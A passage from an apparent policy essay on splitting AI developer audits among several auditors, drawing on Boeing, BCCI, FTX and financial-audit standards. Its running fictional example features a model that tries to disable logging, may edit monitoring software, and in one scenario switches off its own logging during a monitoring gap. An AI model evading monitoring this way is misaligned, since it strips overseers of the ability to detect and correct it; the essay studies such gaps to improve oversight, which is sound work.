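The fragmentation largely explains why reviewers missed the danger, but it does not explain the design. MCAS had no safeguards such as a comparison between sensors or a limit on its authority, and Boeing relied on pilots to correct it. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to a unit inside Boeing. It handed over about 40% of the certification plans at first and more later, along with MCAS safety documents it had originally kept. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The team found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did this work. It believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

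The FAA was also a single regulator with the authority to examine the whole aircraft. The case therefore shows that dividing an analysis can hide a danger even when the reviewers are allowed to read each other's papers, which a split audit forbids. The team did not object to separate documents, provided that somebody analysed the function as a whole and recorded the results clearly.

### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) came closer to a true split audit. It was a global bank that regulators closed in July 1991 after years of fraud. Its founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had divided it into two banks, one based in Luxembourg and one in Grand Cayman, under a holding company. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, and Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. Neither firm had the right to audit the whole group, and for more than a decade neither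 objected.

Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, told US senators that he had insisted on hiring two leading firms because he distrusted the structure. He also explained that two firms might not be enough, because when one BCCI company dealt with another, anyone who knew only one side of the transaction could get "half a picture".

In 1985 the Cayman bank had reported trading losses of about $500 million, roughly equal to BCCI's entire capital. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company but first heard about the losses in February 1986. In May it told BCCI that it would resign unless it could audit the whole group and the bank improved its management and records. It eventually left, and Price Waterhouse audited the whole group from 1987.

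The senators concluded that dividing the audit had significantly helped to hide the fraud in the bank's early years. But much of the fraud took place in Grand Cayman, which Price Waterhouse itself audited. Price Waterhouse accepted the bank's explanation of the 1985 losses and did not carry out a full review, which might have exposed the fraud. After it became the only group auditor, it continued to approve the accounts and did not take its concerns to the Bank of England until spring 1990.

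One reason is that BCCI's managers forged records and colluded with large customers to confirm false information. The bank had also lent money to two Price Waterhouse partnerships, which cast doubt on their independence. A British disciplinary body later fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, over the Cayman office's audits for 1987 to 1989. According to Accountancy Age's *BCCI*, the firm had not properly disclosed the relationship between BCCI and another Cayman group, ICIC. Accountancy Age also published a reply from the chairman of the firm's successor, who said the body had not found that the firm should have rejected the accounts as untrue.

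Moving to one firm did not remove all the boundaries between auditors either, because Price Waterhouse was a network of separate national partnerships. The British partnership signed the group accounts using written summaries from the others. The American partnership audited BCCI's US branches competently but did not learn that BCCI secretly owned First American, a US banking group. The senators found no evidence that the British partnership had told the American one.

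Dividing the audit therefore helped BCCI hide its fraud, but ending the division was not enough to expose it quickly. Unlike a developer with honest but incomplete records, BCCI had managers who knew where the boundary between the auditors ran and could arrange transactions across it. An AI developer that draws its own compartments could likewise arrange its activities so that no single auditor sees the whole of them.

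### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. John J. Ray III, who took over as chief executive to manage the bankruptcy, sorted its companies into four groups, all of which its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had controlled. Ray (2022), in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, reported that two of the groups had their 2021 accounts audited, each by a different firm. The asset figures in the table come from later, unaudited balance sheets, which Ray did not trust.

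| Group | Auditor | Stated assets, 30 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Armanino | $1.36 billion |
| International exchange | Prager Metis | $2.26 billion |
| Alameda Research, a trading firm | No audited accounts found | $13.46 billion |
| Venture investments | No audited accounts found | About $2.0 billion |

On paper, roughly four-fifths of the assets were in groups for which Ray could find no audit at all. The greatest danger was that Alameda had been using the money of the international exchange's customers, which an auditor could recognise only with facts from both companies. The split between Armanino and Prager Metis mattered much less, and combining their findings would not have shown what Alameda owed.

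Prager Metis could have asked more about Alameda. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, alleged that the firm had not adequately assessed whether it had the competence and resources for the audit and, most significantly, had failed to understand the extra risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. CPA Practice Advisor's *Prager Metis to Pay $1.95 Million to Settle SEC Charges* adds that the firm had information about the relationship but lacked the "basic understanding and competence" to evaluate it. A former auditor quoted in CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) inferred that many other firms must have turned FTX down.

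Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the allegations. In April 2026 the SEC settled on the same basis with Francis Decker, who had led the audits. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026), the SEC found that he did not sufficiently understand FTX or its markets.

The company's own controls were also extremely weak. Ray found no accurate list of bank accounts and no accounting department, and he understood that many of the companies had never held a board meeting. Fraud, poor controls and a poor audit explain most of the failure. Splitting the audit contributed mainly by leaving Alameda out. To avoid a similar gap, the designers of a split audit should list every part of the company, including affiliates that train or run its models, before assigning any part to an auditor.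 They can then see which parts have no auditor.

### Passing on written assumptions

Computer scientists face a similar problem when a program is too large to check in one piece. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each component guarantees a certain result if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. The proofs support a conclusion about the whole program only if other components guarantee each assumption or somebody checks it separately. Safety engineers use the same idea in modular safety cases. They divide the argument that a system is safe into modules, and each module lists the claims it supports and the claims it relies on from other modules.

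Auditors could exchange such statements without sharing the evidence behind them. The three auditors in the earlier example might have written the following.

| Auditor | What it found | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Model auditor | The model tried to switch off logging in 2 of 1,000 tasks | Monitoring covers every task in real use |
| Security auditor | The model may edit the monitoring software | The monitoring system flags any harmful edit, so staff can reverse it |
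| Operations auditor | Monitoring failed for seven hours in the month | Nothing able to tamper with the monitoring software was active during the gap |

The operations auditor's finding contradicts the model auditor's assumption, and the security auditor's finding casts doubt on the operations auditor's assumption. Anyone can see both problems by reading the three rows together, so no auditor has to show the others a test transcript, a plan of the defences or a log.

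Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to list the assumptions under which a part can represent the whole company. They also want a finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. In a split audit, the model auditor could not see changes to the company's monitoring, so it would need notice of each one.

The method works only if the assumptions are precise. "Monitoring is adequate" is too vague to contradict anything, whereas "no gap lasts longer than ten minutes while the model can edit code" is easy to test. Auditors also cannot write down assumptions they do not realise they are making.

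Another danger is that each auditor assumes what the other is supposed to check. The security auditor might say that the permissions are safe as long as monitoring works, and the operations auditor that monitoring works as long as nobody misuses those permissions. Both statements can be true even if the model has misused its permissions and disabled the monitoring. At least one auditor has to test its side directly, for instance by trying to disable the monitoring with the model's permissions.

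Boeing's experience shows that recording assumptions is not enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing kept them in coordination sheets, apart from the system it used to manage design requirements, and had no obvious way to check that they stayed valid as the design changed. Boeing reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would react to a faulty sensor. It did not formally validate them, and MCAS undermined them.

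### Assigning an auditor to the boundaries

Another remedy is to appoint a boundary auditor responsible for the connections between compartments. The work grows quickly with the number of compartments, since four have six pairs to compare and eight have 28. The boundary auditor would not need all the evidence in each compartment. It could receive a shared timeline showing when each large computing job, monitoring failure, change of permissions and model release began and ended, with code names in place of descriptions.

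At the fictional developer, this timeline would show that monitoring failed while a model with permission to edit the monitoring software was active. The boundary auditor could then ask the model auditor how that model behaves, and might also run some checks itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to confirm that the company has deployed the same one. If the model auditor passed this signature to the boundary auditor, the boundary auditor could detect a substitution without learning how either model works.

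Some problems will leave no trace in the timeline, such as a flaw in the training data that matters only when combined with a particular tool. The timeline would also help an intruder, so the developer should release it only after a delay, as with the alarm records.

A boundary auditor also needs to see more than the summaries others choose for it. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how the parts worked together in the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that the pilots needed sound information from the engineers, and that fragmented system descriptions and safety assessments made this hard to provide. Some of its members recommended a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design. The equivalent for a boundary auditor is the right to demand the underlying records when two entries do not fit together.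 A lead auditor could hold that right too, although searching for new connections is different work from combining finished reports.

### Planting test problems

Neither of these remedies includes a way to measure how well it works. One way is to plant harmless problems that cross a boundary and count how many the auditors find. For example, the company could run a large job with a misleading label and record a matching gap in a monitoring log. Software testers use a similar method, often called error seeding, to estimate how many faults they have missed.

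If the auditors find three of ten planted problems, their detection rate is about 30%. If they also find three real cross-boundary problems, the same rate suggests that about ten exist and seven remain undetected. But ten planted problems are too few to measure the rate precisely, since finding three of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The result also depends on how closely the planted problems resemble real ones. People tend to plant problems they can imagine, which auditors can imagine too. Whoever plants them has to know several compartments, so giving an outsider this job would weaken the split. Company staff already have that knowledge but could choose easy problems or warn the auditors. To limit this, staff could supply a large set of possible problems and let an outside body pick some at random. The company would also need a sealed record of every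 planted problem, so that nobody later mistakes one for real misconduct or dismisses a real finding as planted.

### Using overlap to estimate what auditors missed

Overlap lets the same auditor see more of the facts that need to be connected. Suppose each item of evidence goes to two of the four compartments, chosen at random, instead of one. The share of two-fact problems that no single auditor can see falls from 75% to 17%, and the share of three-fact problems falls from 94% to 53%. Each secret then reaches 12 people instead of six, though a narrower, deliberately chosen overlap would expose less. At BCCI, for instance, giving both firms the records of transactions between the two banks would have let each firm see both sides of them.

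Overlap also lets auditors estimate how many problems they have all missed. Suppose two auditors examine the same material independently. The first finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's problems, which suggests that its 10 problems are half of a total of about 20. Together the auditors found 16 different problems, so about four remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common. Biologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

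The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Both auditors could have found every problem in the shared material.
- Finding a problem did not make the other auditor more or less likely to find it.
- Each auditor was equally likely to find any of the problems.
- The problems did not change between the two examinations.
- Somebody can tell when two reports describe the same problem.

The third assumption is the least realistic, because some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 30 problems. Both auditors always find the six obvious ones, and each finds one in five of the other 24. Each auditor will typically find about 11 problems, with about seven in common, and the formula will give a total of about 17. Together they will have found about 15, so they will believe that about two remain when there are actually about 15 left. The estimate will also be too low if the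 auditors give each other hints, so they should not compare notes until both have finished. If they look for different kinds of problem, the estimate will be too high.

The result is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If the auditors had found five problems in common instead of six, the estimate would be 24, and with seven, about 17. The estimate is more useful as a warning than as a count. If two competent auditors examine the same records and find almost entirely different problems, there are probably many more that neither found.

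Such an estimate is impossible when a split audit has no overlap. No two auditors examine the same material, so no problem can appear on two lists, and the formula would divide by zero. Four short lists might mean that the company has few problems or that the auditors are poor at finding them. The auditors at OpenAI whose subjects overlap could compare their lists in this way only if they examined the same training run.

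Even with overlap, the estimate covers only problems that both auditors could have recognised from the material they shared. If both examine the monitoring records but neither knows what the models may edit, neither will list the dangerous seven-hour gap, and the estimate will not include it. The estimate would cover such problems only if two auditors each saw both sides of the boundary. The developer could limit the exposure by giving them every kind of record for two or three weeks chosen at random. The auditors would learn little from that sample about rare events in the other weeks, but it would be their only direct measure of how often they miss problems that cross a boundary.

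## Combining separate findings into one conclusion

A split audit produces a separate report on each auditor's compartment, but boards, regulators and customers mostly want to know about the company as a whole, so somebody has to combine the reports. Allowing that person or body to read more material can help them find more problems at this stage, but it also increases the amount of information that could leak.

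### Five ways to combine the reports

A lead auditor that is allowed to read all the evidence can detect the most problems. It doesn't rely on the other auditors to recognise which facts matter, so it can notice when a log that one of them found unremarkable contradicts a transcript that another read months earlier. However, giving one auditor this much access recreates the single large target for hackers that the developer split the audit to avoid. This method suits a developer that already trusts one outside body with nearly everything, as Anthropic trusts METR, and hires the other auditors for their skills.

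A lead auditor could instead see only each auditor's conclusions and the written assumptions behind them. It could detect a contradiction between two statements, but not one that depends on something nobody wrote down. The lead would hold no weights or code, but it would still need good security because four short reports listing failed controls would help an intruder. This method is suitable when auditors can state their claims exactly, such as hours of monitoring or numbers of chips, and the developer's secrets are worth much more together than apart.

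The auditors could also meet on the developer's premises for a day or two, with one person from each of the four firms. They would work from evidence on the company's machines and take away only an agreed statement. Because they can question each other, they may uncover assumptions that none of them had written down. Hackers who broke into an audit firm would find no record of the session, but all four participants would have heard about every compartment. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking what they remember, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%.

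A joint session has two practical problems. The company controls the room and the machines, so it could listen in or press for changes to the statement. And if someone challenges an auditor's conclusion a year later, the auditor has no papers to defend it with unless somebody keeps a sealed record. The method therefore suits a few serious claims better than a whole audit.

A government body could instead receive every auditor's unredacted report. It would see the passages that the developer removed from the public versions, and it could compare developers. If the law lets it demand records, it can also investigate contradictions rather than only note them. Until it uses that power, it knows no more than a lead auditor that reads only conclusions. Its files would describe every developer's weaknesses in one place, which would make them a target for foreign intelligence services. This method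 best suits findings about weapons or espionage, which may require staff with security clearances.

Finally, the auditors can publish separately and leave readers to combine the reports, as in OpenAI's programme. This gives no additional outsider access to the company, but readers can detect only the contradictions that remain after redaction. Buck Shlegeris describes a report whose conclusion relies on facts it does not state as "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean this as a criticism. Two such reports are very hard to combine, because any contradiction may lie in the missing facts. Leaving the work to readers is reasonable if the claims don't depend on each other, or if a mistake would do little harm.

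A developer can use more than one of these methods. For example, a lead auditor could compare the written conclusions first and call a joint session only for the contradictions it cannot resolve.

### How financial auditors direct other firms

Financial auditors have detailed rules for this work because a multinational company's accounts combine those of many subsidiaries, often in countries where only local firms may audit. The international standard is *ISA 600 (Revised)* (2022), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It calls the lead auditor the "group auditor" and the others "component auditors".

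The group auditor first decides which parts of the company need audit work and who will do it. It tells each component auditor which risks matter and how large an error must be to need reporting. It also gives them the names of related parties, meaning people or businesses with close ties to the group, and asks them to report any others they find. This exchange matters because the worst dangers can lie in dealings between affiliates, as they did at BCCI and FTX.

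Each component auditor later reports whether it did the work requested, its overall conclusion, and any significant errors, weak controls, signs of bias by management or suspected fraud. The group auditor then decides how much of the underlying file to read. A summary memorandum may be enough if, for instance, the component auditor only ran specific tests that the group auditor chose.

That condition matters for an AI audit when the lead auditor sees only the specialists' conclusions. The lead knows what a pass means if it designed the tests, but if each specialist chose its own, the lead also needs a description of the tests, though not necessarily the full results.

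But a lead auditor that designs all the tests may overlook dangers that a specialist would have recognised. PwC, one of the largest accounting networks, similarly argued in its comments on the draft of the revised standard that component auditors' own risk assessments had helped to avoid missing component-level risks. PwC had an interest in the outcome, but the argument applies equally to a biologist or a penetration tester working under a generalist lead.

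The group auditor must also check how the parts fit together, by confirming that the accounts include every business they should and that the company has correctly removed transactions between its own subsidiaries. A boundary auditor does similar work in a split AI audit.

### Small errors that add up

Another rule covers errors that are each tolerable but add up to one that isn't. Suppose that an error of $10 million would mislead a group's investors, and that five subsidiaries each have an undetected error of $3 million. Each error is below $10 million, but the group's accounts are wrong by $15 million if the errors are all in the same direction. The IAASB calls this "aggregation risk" and requires the group auditor to set a lower error limit for each component than for the group.

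If four auditors each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing their own part, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. To keep the chance for the whole company at 5%, each auditor would have to reduce its own to about 1.3%. A lead auditor that combines four reports of "95% confidence" and reports 95% for the company therefore overstates its confidence, even before considering risks that span more than one auditor's part.

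### Supervising another firm or dividing responsibility

In the United States, a lead auditor can choose between two arrangements, each with its own rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the lead auditor supervises the other firm. It sends written instructions covering the scope of the work, the relevant risks and the largest error it can tolerate. It then reviews the other firm's planned tests and changes them if necessary. After finishing the work, the other firm confirms in writing that it followed the instructions, or explains where it did not. The lead auditor reviews specified documents from the other firm's file and decides whether it needs more evidence.

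Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, the lead auditor divides responsibility with the other firm instead of supervising it. The lead's report must name the other firm and disclose how much of the company that firm audited, for instance as a percentage of total assets or revenue. In the PCAOB's sample wording, the lead's opinion on that portion is "based solely on the report of" the other firm. The lead must still confirm that the other firm is independent and has the necessary licence. It must also make sure that somebody tests how the accounts are combined, including transactions between the parts.

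Audits that divide responsibility are uncommon, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2022). US rules have also moved towards closer supervision. Amendments for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024 aim to increase the lead auditor's involvement in other auditors' work and its evaluation of that work (Center for Audit Quality [CAQ], 2024).

Dividing responsibility is closer to a split AI audit, because the lead auditor relies on a report whose evidence it has not reviewed. The requirement to state each firm's share of the audit would be harder to copy. A percentage of assets gives investors a fair idea of how much of a company another firm examined. Risk at an AI developer has no comparable unit, and a model that uses 2% of the chips could account for most of the danger. A list of which auditor tested each claim would be more informative than a percentage.

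Brundage and colleagues consider the possibility of a lead AI auditor acting as a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the real work. Financial auditing has a partial remedy in the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, which requires a firm to consider whether its own share of the audit is large enough for it to serve as lead, taking into account the risks in the parts it examines and how closely it supervises the other auditors.

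### What the lead must do when access is refused

Before a group audit begins, the company's management must agree to provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to the people the auditors need to question. If management later blocks access, the IAASB requires the group auditor to consider how much this affects its opinion. The auditor may also have to reconsider whether it can trust management's other answers.

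If an auditor could not give any opinion because of management's restrictions, it must turn down the job or resign. Where the law prevents that, it must do what work it can and issue a disclaimer, a formal statement that it has no opinion. If the problem is narrower, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, approving the accounts "except for" a specified matter.

The standard includes an example in which a company owns a $15 million stake in a foreign business, a quarter of the company's $60 million in total assets. The group auditor has read the foreign business's audited accounts and the other auditor's clean report, but is not allowed to see the records or speak to the management or the other auditor. It decides that it doesn't have enough evidence about the stake, and that the possible error is significant but does not undermine the accounts as a whole, so it gives a qualified opinion.

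A lead AI auditor that sees only the other auditors' conclusions should at least be able to question them about their work. The IAASB accepts several alternatives when the law prevents another auditor's files from leaving a country. The group auditor can visit the other firm to read the files, read them remotely where that is legal, ask for a memorandum, or discuss the procedures and evidence with the people who did the work. If none of these provides enough evidence, the group auditor has to consider modifying its opinion. An AI developer could allow the memorandum and the discussion without letting the lead auditor read the underlying files.

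Refusals are harder to handle in public ratings of AI companies. Shlegeris says a rater can either give an uncooperative developer a bad score or make a best guess. A best guess rewards a company for hiding poor results, while an automatic bad score makes the rating less believable. For example, he says AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then said they found the ratings less credible. A qualified opinion or a disclaimer partly avoids this choice, because the auditor neither guesses nor claims that the company is unsafe. But it puts pressure on the developer only if customers, insurers or regulators treat a missing opinion as a bad sign.

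### Whether audits by several firms turn out worse

Research on financial audits offers some evidence about the effects of relying on other auditors. In *The use and characteristics of component auditors*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) studied 3,675 US public companies, using forms on which audit firms must now disclose any component auditors (other firms that took part in the audit). They found that 37.6% of the companies had at least one component auditor abroad. These companies paid higher audit fees, but using a component auditor was not in itself associated with significantly more restatements (corrections to published accounts) or longer delays.

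In 1,381 audits that used component auditors, the lead auditor worked with an average of 3.7 other firms, which together accounted for 18.3% of the hours. A larger share of hours was associated with a higher likelihood of restatement, longer delays and higher fees, but the number of firms generally was not. *The use and characteristics of foreign component auditors in U.S. multinational audits* (2020) is a later published version of the study. The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of accountants, reports the same pattern in a sample of 7,582 company-years.

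These results do not prove that component auditors cause mistakes. Large companies with complicated foreign operations use them more, and such companies' accounts are harder to get right whoever audits them. The pattern remained when Burke and colleagues adjusted for several measures of complexity and when they compared similar companies, but these methods can only account for differences that researchers can measure. An unusually confusing subsidiary in Brazil, for example, may both require many hours of local audit work and lead the company to correct its accounts later.

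The more detailed results suggest that coordination and skill matter. Work was associated with worse outcomes only when it was done in countries with low English proficiency or a large time difference from the lead auditor. The same was mostly true of work by less competent firms. The study measured competence by a firm's number of certified accountants and its experience in the client's industry. Competent firms could offset the difficulties of distance. Low competence may also explain why an earlier study of 149 companies, by Dee and colleagues, linked the disclosed use of component auditors to lower quality. Burke and colleagues suggest that the auditors in that sample were small firms with little experience of US audits.

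*Do Foreign Component Auditors Harm Financial Reporting Quality?* reports a more favourable result. It compares equivalent foreign subsidiaries of US companies, some with a component auditor and some without, and finds better financial reporting where the lead auditor engaged one. Both findings can be true, because a local auditor may improve the accounts of the subsidiary it examines while a company that needs many such auditors still has more errors overall.

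Lead auditors' supervision of other firms remains a weak point even under detailed rules. The SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* describes continuing shortcomings in how lead auditors plan, supervise and evaluate other firms' work, including work by members of their own international networks.

The research suggests that in a split AI audit, the lead auditor's distance from the work is a bigger concern than the number of auditors. In financial audits that used other firms, those firms did less than a fifth of the hours on average, but the lead in an AI audit might do almost none of the testing if it sees only conclusions. AI auditors also lack the shared standards that financial auditors follow. However, the specialists may be much more competent in their fields than any lead, and the financial evidence is most reassuring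 in that situation.

### Carve-outs in reports on cloud services

Technology companies often buy services from each other and need to know whether their suppliers are secure. Many suppliers give them a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A supplier often has suppliers of its own, so the accountant needs a way to deal with controls at a company they have not visited.

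Suppose a payroll company stores its customers' data with a cloud provider. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the cloud provider's relevant controls and the accountant tests them too. The cloud provider must cooperate and make its own formal statement about its controls. Under the carve-out method, the report names the service the cloud provider performs but doesn't describe the provider's controls, and the accountant doesn't test them. The report does list the controls the payroll company assumes the provider has, such as guards at its data centres.

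A customer that receives a carve-out report has to check several things:

- whether the cloud provider has its own report, and whether that report covers the service in question
- whether the two reports cover the same period
- whether the provider's accountant tested the controls that the first report assumes
- whether either accountant found failures
- whether the cloud provider's report carves out yet another supplier.

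It is easy to overlook that the reports may cover different periods. If the payroll company's report covers January to December and the cloud provider's covers the 12 months to September, no accountant has tested the provider's controls for October to December. Most SOC 2 reports also list controls that customers must operate, such as removing former employees' accounts. Both reports can therefore be clean even if the provider's controls failed in those three months or the customer never removed the accounts.

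Each report in a split AI audit is effectively a carve-out report, because it omits the other auditors' compartments. The same checks apply, but outsiders often cannot make them because the matching report may be confidential, so someone with access to all the reports has to. The combined conclusion can cover only the period that all the relevant reports share, and it lapses when any part it depends on lapses. Ordinary carve-outs may matter too. For instance, if a developer rents its servers, the cloud company's employees may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights, and an auditor confined to the developer would not have tested how well the cloud company controls that access.

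### Who audits at each assurance level

The four AI Assurance Levels differ in how many auditors take part and who combines their work. At AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues expect a single evaluation organisation or a small team. At AAL-2, one or more accredited organisations do the audit and, if necessary, use subcontractors for specialised subjects such as security or biology. A lead auditor coordinates them and takes responsibility. The lead is supposed to combine evidence from different subjects and ensure that the specialists together cover the whole scope.

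At AAL-3, several accredited auditors work with the developer for years. The lead auditor can subcontract to specialist teams, and funding must come from a source other than the developer. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, so this level combines a lead auditor who has full access with the fourth method above.

The proposal describes AAL-4 in two slightly different ways. The first has multiple independently selected teams, each with full access to the organisation and no shared dependencies, which duplicates the audit rather than splitting it. The second has one or more accredited lead auditors with a range of subcontractors, and adds that government involvement is probably necessary.

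The proposal states that an AAL-3 audit assumes that "at least one auditor is honest and competent". In a split audit, every auditor must be honest and competent, because nobody else examines that auditor's compartment. Suppose each of four auditors independently has a 2% chance of being dishonest or incompetent. The chance that some part of a split audit is unreliable is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%. If all four examine the whole company, the chance that none of them is reliable is 0.02^4, less than one in a million. A split audit that aimed for the highest level would therefore need at least two independent teams in every compartment, and someone to combine their results.

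### Four reports on the fictional developer

The fictional developer's four auditors have finished their reports on June. Suppose a lead auditor receives only their conclusions and assumptions and must decide whether two of the developer's claims are true. The operations auditor has accepted both.

| | Large runs | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | It disclosed every large training run | It monitored all internal use of its strongest model |
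| Operations auditor's finding | The compute accounts match the list of disclosed runs | Monitoring worked except for seven harmless hours on 20 June |
| Operations auditor's assumption | The accounts cover all the company's chips, and nobody altered them | Nothing able to tamper with the monitoring software was active during the gap |
| Governance auditor's finding | The board approved contracts for 100,000 chips | None that bears on the claim |
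| Security auditor's finding | The model cannot edit the compute accounts, and few employees can | The model may edit the monitoring software |
| Model auditor's finding | None that bears on the claim | The model tried to switch off logging in 2 of 1,000 tasks |

The lead looks for a finding that supports or contradicts each assumption. For large runs, it asks the operations auditor how many chips the accounts cover. The answer is 100,000, which matches the contracts, and the security auditor's finding makes it unlikely that anyone altered the accounts. The lead keeps the claim and states in its report the remaining assumption, that the company used no chips outside the contracts the board approved. Together, the four reports provide better evidence for the claim than the operations auditor had alone.

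The monitoring claim has the problem already seen in the auditors' written assumptions. The lead learns that the model was running during the gap, so the lead needs to know whether the model changed the monitoring software. Such a change could also have made the records for the rest of the month unreliable. The security auditor can check this by comparing the software with the last version the staff approved.

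The lead's conclusion depends on the result:

- If the two versions match, the doubt is probably confined to the gap. The lead gives a qualified conclusion: the company monitored all internal use of the model in June, except for seven hours on 20 June.
- If they differ and nobody can explain why, the lead can accept the claim only for the days before 20 June.
- If the company refuses the comparison, the lead has no evidence that the later records are reliable. It reaches the same limited conclusion and reports the refusal.

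Even if the versions match, the lead still has to tell the model auditor, which relied on unbroken monitoring, that the model has permission to edit the monitoring software, so that the auditor's finding carries the same exception. The lead should also wait to publish the details until the company has removed that permission.

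## Deciding who answers for a missed problem

Suppose nobody had compared the fictional developer's four reports for June, and an engineer discovered in October that the model had switched off its own logging during the seven-hour gap. All four auditors had passed the company. The contracts should settle in advance who is responsible for missing a problem like this, because that affects how hard each auditor looks.

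One auditor can sign for the whole company and answer for everything, each auditor can answer for its own compartment, or all of them can answer jointly. In the June case, the lead auditor is to blame under the first rule. Under the second, nobody is to blame, because each auditor judged its own part reasonably. Under the third, all four are to blame, including the governance auditor, which saw only decision logs.

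### How each rule affects the auditors' effort

Answering for a mistake can mean paying a fine or damages, losing a licence, or losing clients. The example below treats all of these as a financial penalty.

Suppose one auditor's compartment contains a serious problem, and the auditor can spend 3 on extra work that raises its chance of finding the problem by 10 percentage points. If it alone would pay a penalty of 40 for missing the problem, the extra work saves it 0.10 × 40 = 4 on average, more than the work costs. If four auditors share the penalty equally, each pays 10, and the work saves the auditor only 1 on average. It will then skip the work, even though the work would save the four of them 4 in total.

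Finding a cross-boundary problem saves an auditor money only if that auditor would bear more than 75% of the penalty for missing it, so even two auditors who split the penalty equally would skip the work. The table shows how much the work saves the auditor who does it, assuming it costs the same throughout.

| Rule | Problem inside one compartment | Problem that crosses a boundary |
|---|---|---|
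| One signatory answers for everything | 4 for the signatory, 0 for any other auditor | 4 for the signatory, 0 for any other auditor |
| Each auditor answers for its own compartment | 4 | 0 |
| All four share one penalty | 1 | 1 |
| All four pay the full penalty | 4 | 4 |

A lead auditor that signs alone has a strong reason to look for problems, but it cannot do the extra work itself if it sees only the other auditors' conclusions. It can pay a specialist 3 to do the work, or write a contract that passes more than 30 of the penalty on to the specialist. If it pays for the work, it must also be able to confirm that the specialist did it. If it can't, it will probably demand wider access, which weakens the secrecy the split provides, or turn the job down.

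Making each auditor answer for its own part of the audit works well for problems within a part but fails for problems between parts, where BCCI's managers hid many of their transactions. A developer can fix this by hiring a boundary auditor to answer for the connections between parts, so that someone also stands to lose 40 for missing a problem there.

Charging every auditor the full penalty raises the total to 160. In a split audit, three of the four would also pay for a problem they could not have found, because they had no right to see the records. They would raise their fees to cover the risk or turn down the work. The rule makes more sense in a duplicated audit, where every auditor could have found the problem.

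Under any rule, an auditor can pay no more than its total assets. If those are 25, the extra work saves it at most 2.5, and it will skip the work even when it alone is responsible. Some AI auditors are small nonprofits, so the threat of being banned from auditing may influence them more than a fine they could not pay.

### Evidence from joint audits

In a joint audit, a company hires two audit firms that sign one opinion on its accounts. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966, and Denmark required them from 1930 to 2005, according to Marnet's *Joint Audit & quality*. About 50 other countries require them for certain markets or industries.

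Auditors in a joint audit can see more of each other's work than auditors in a split audit. Two joint auditors may divide the work, but both sign for the whole company, so each has a reason to look at the other's files and normally the right to do so. In a split audit, each auditor can see only its own compartment. Joint audits are therefore useful evidence about shared responsibility, but not about problems that span compartments.

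The main theoretical argument against joint audits resembles the example above. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled joint audits mathematically and found that pairing a big firm with a small one can make the evidence less precise, because it encourages free-riding, in which one firm relies on the other's work.

Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that the big firm would pay 30 of the penalty and the small firm 10. The extra work would save the small firm 1, which is less than the work costs, so it would leave the work to its partner. The big firm would save exactly what the work costs, so it would gain nothing by doing it either. A large accounting firm and a small AI evaluation lab could have the same problem if both signed one opinion.

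Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander note in *Who's Watching?* that research on past audits does not support the claim that joint audits improve quality. The European Commission had suggested that joint audits would make auditors more sceptical by making them more accountable. After Denmark dropped its joint audit requirement, companies that kept two auditors paid more, and *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (2017) concluded that better quality could not explain the higher fees. The extra cost shrank over time.

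These findings fit the free-riding argument without proving it, because a joint audit could also fail to improve quality for other reasons, such as poor coordination. Researchers also cannot observe audit quality directly, and Marnet complains that many of the studies rely on disputed substitutes for it, though his review appears on the website of Mazars, an audit firm with an interest in joint audits. Which firms are paired may also matter. *The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2017) found that in France the mix of large and smaller firms was associated with how companies wrote down goodwill, the premium they had paid for businesses they bought.

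Denmark's experience also suggests that a rule giving smaller firms a place in large audits may help keep them in business, whatever its effect on audit quality. The share of the four largest firms in the study's sample grew after the requirement ended. Keeping smaller firms in business matters in AI, which has few qualified auditors.

### Pressure from the developer

An auditor may also overlook a problem on purpose. Economists call an auditor or regulator "captured" if it serves the company it is supposed to check, perhaps in return for money, future contracts or a job. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model to argue that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can reduce this danger.

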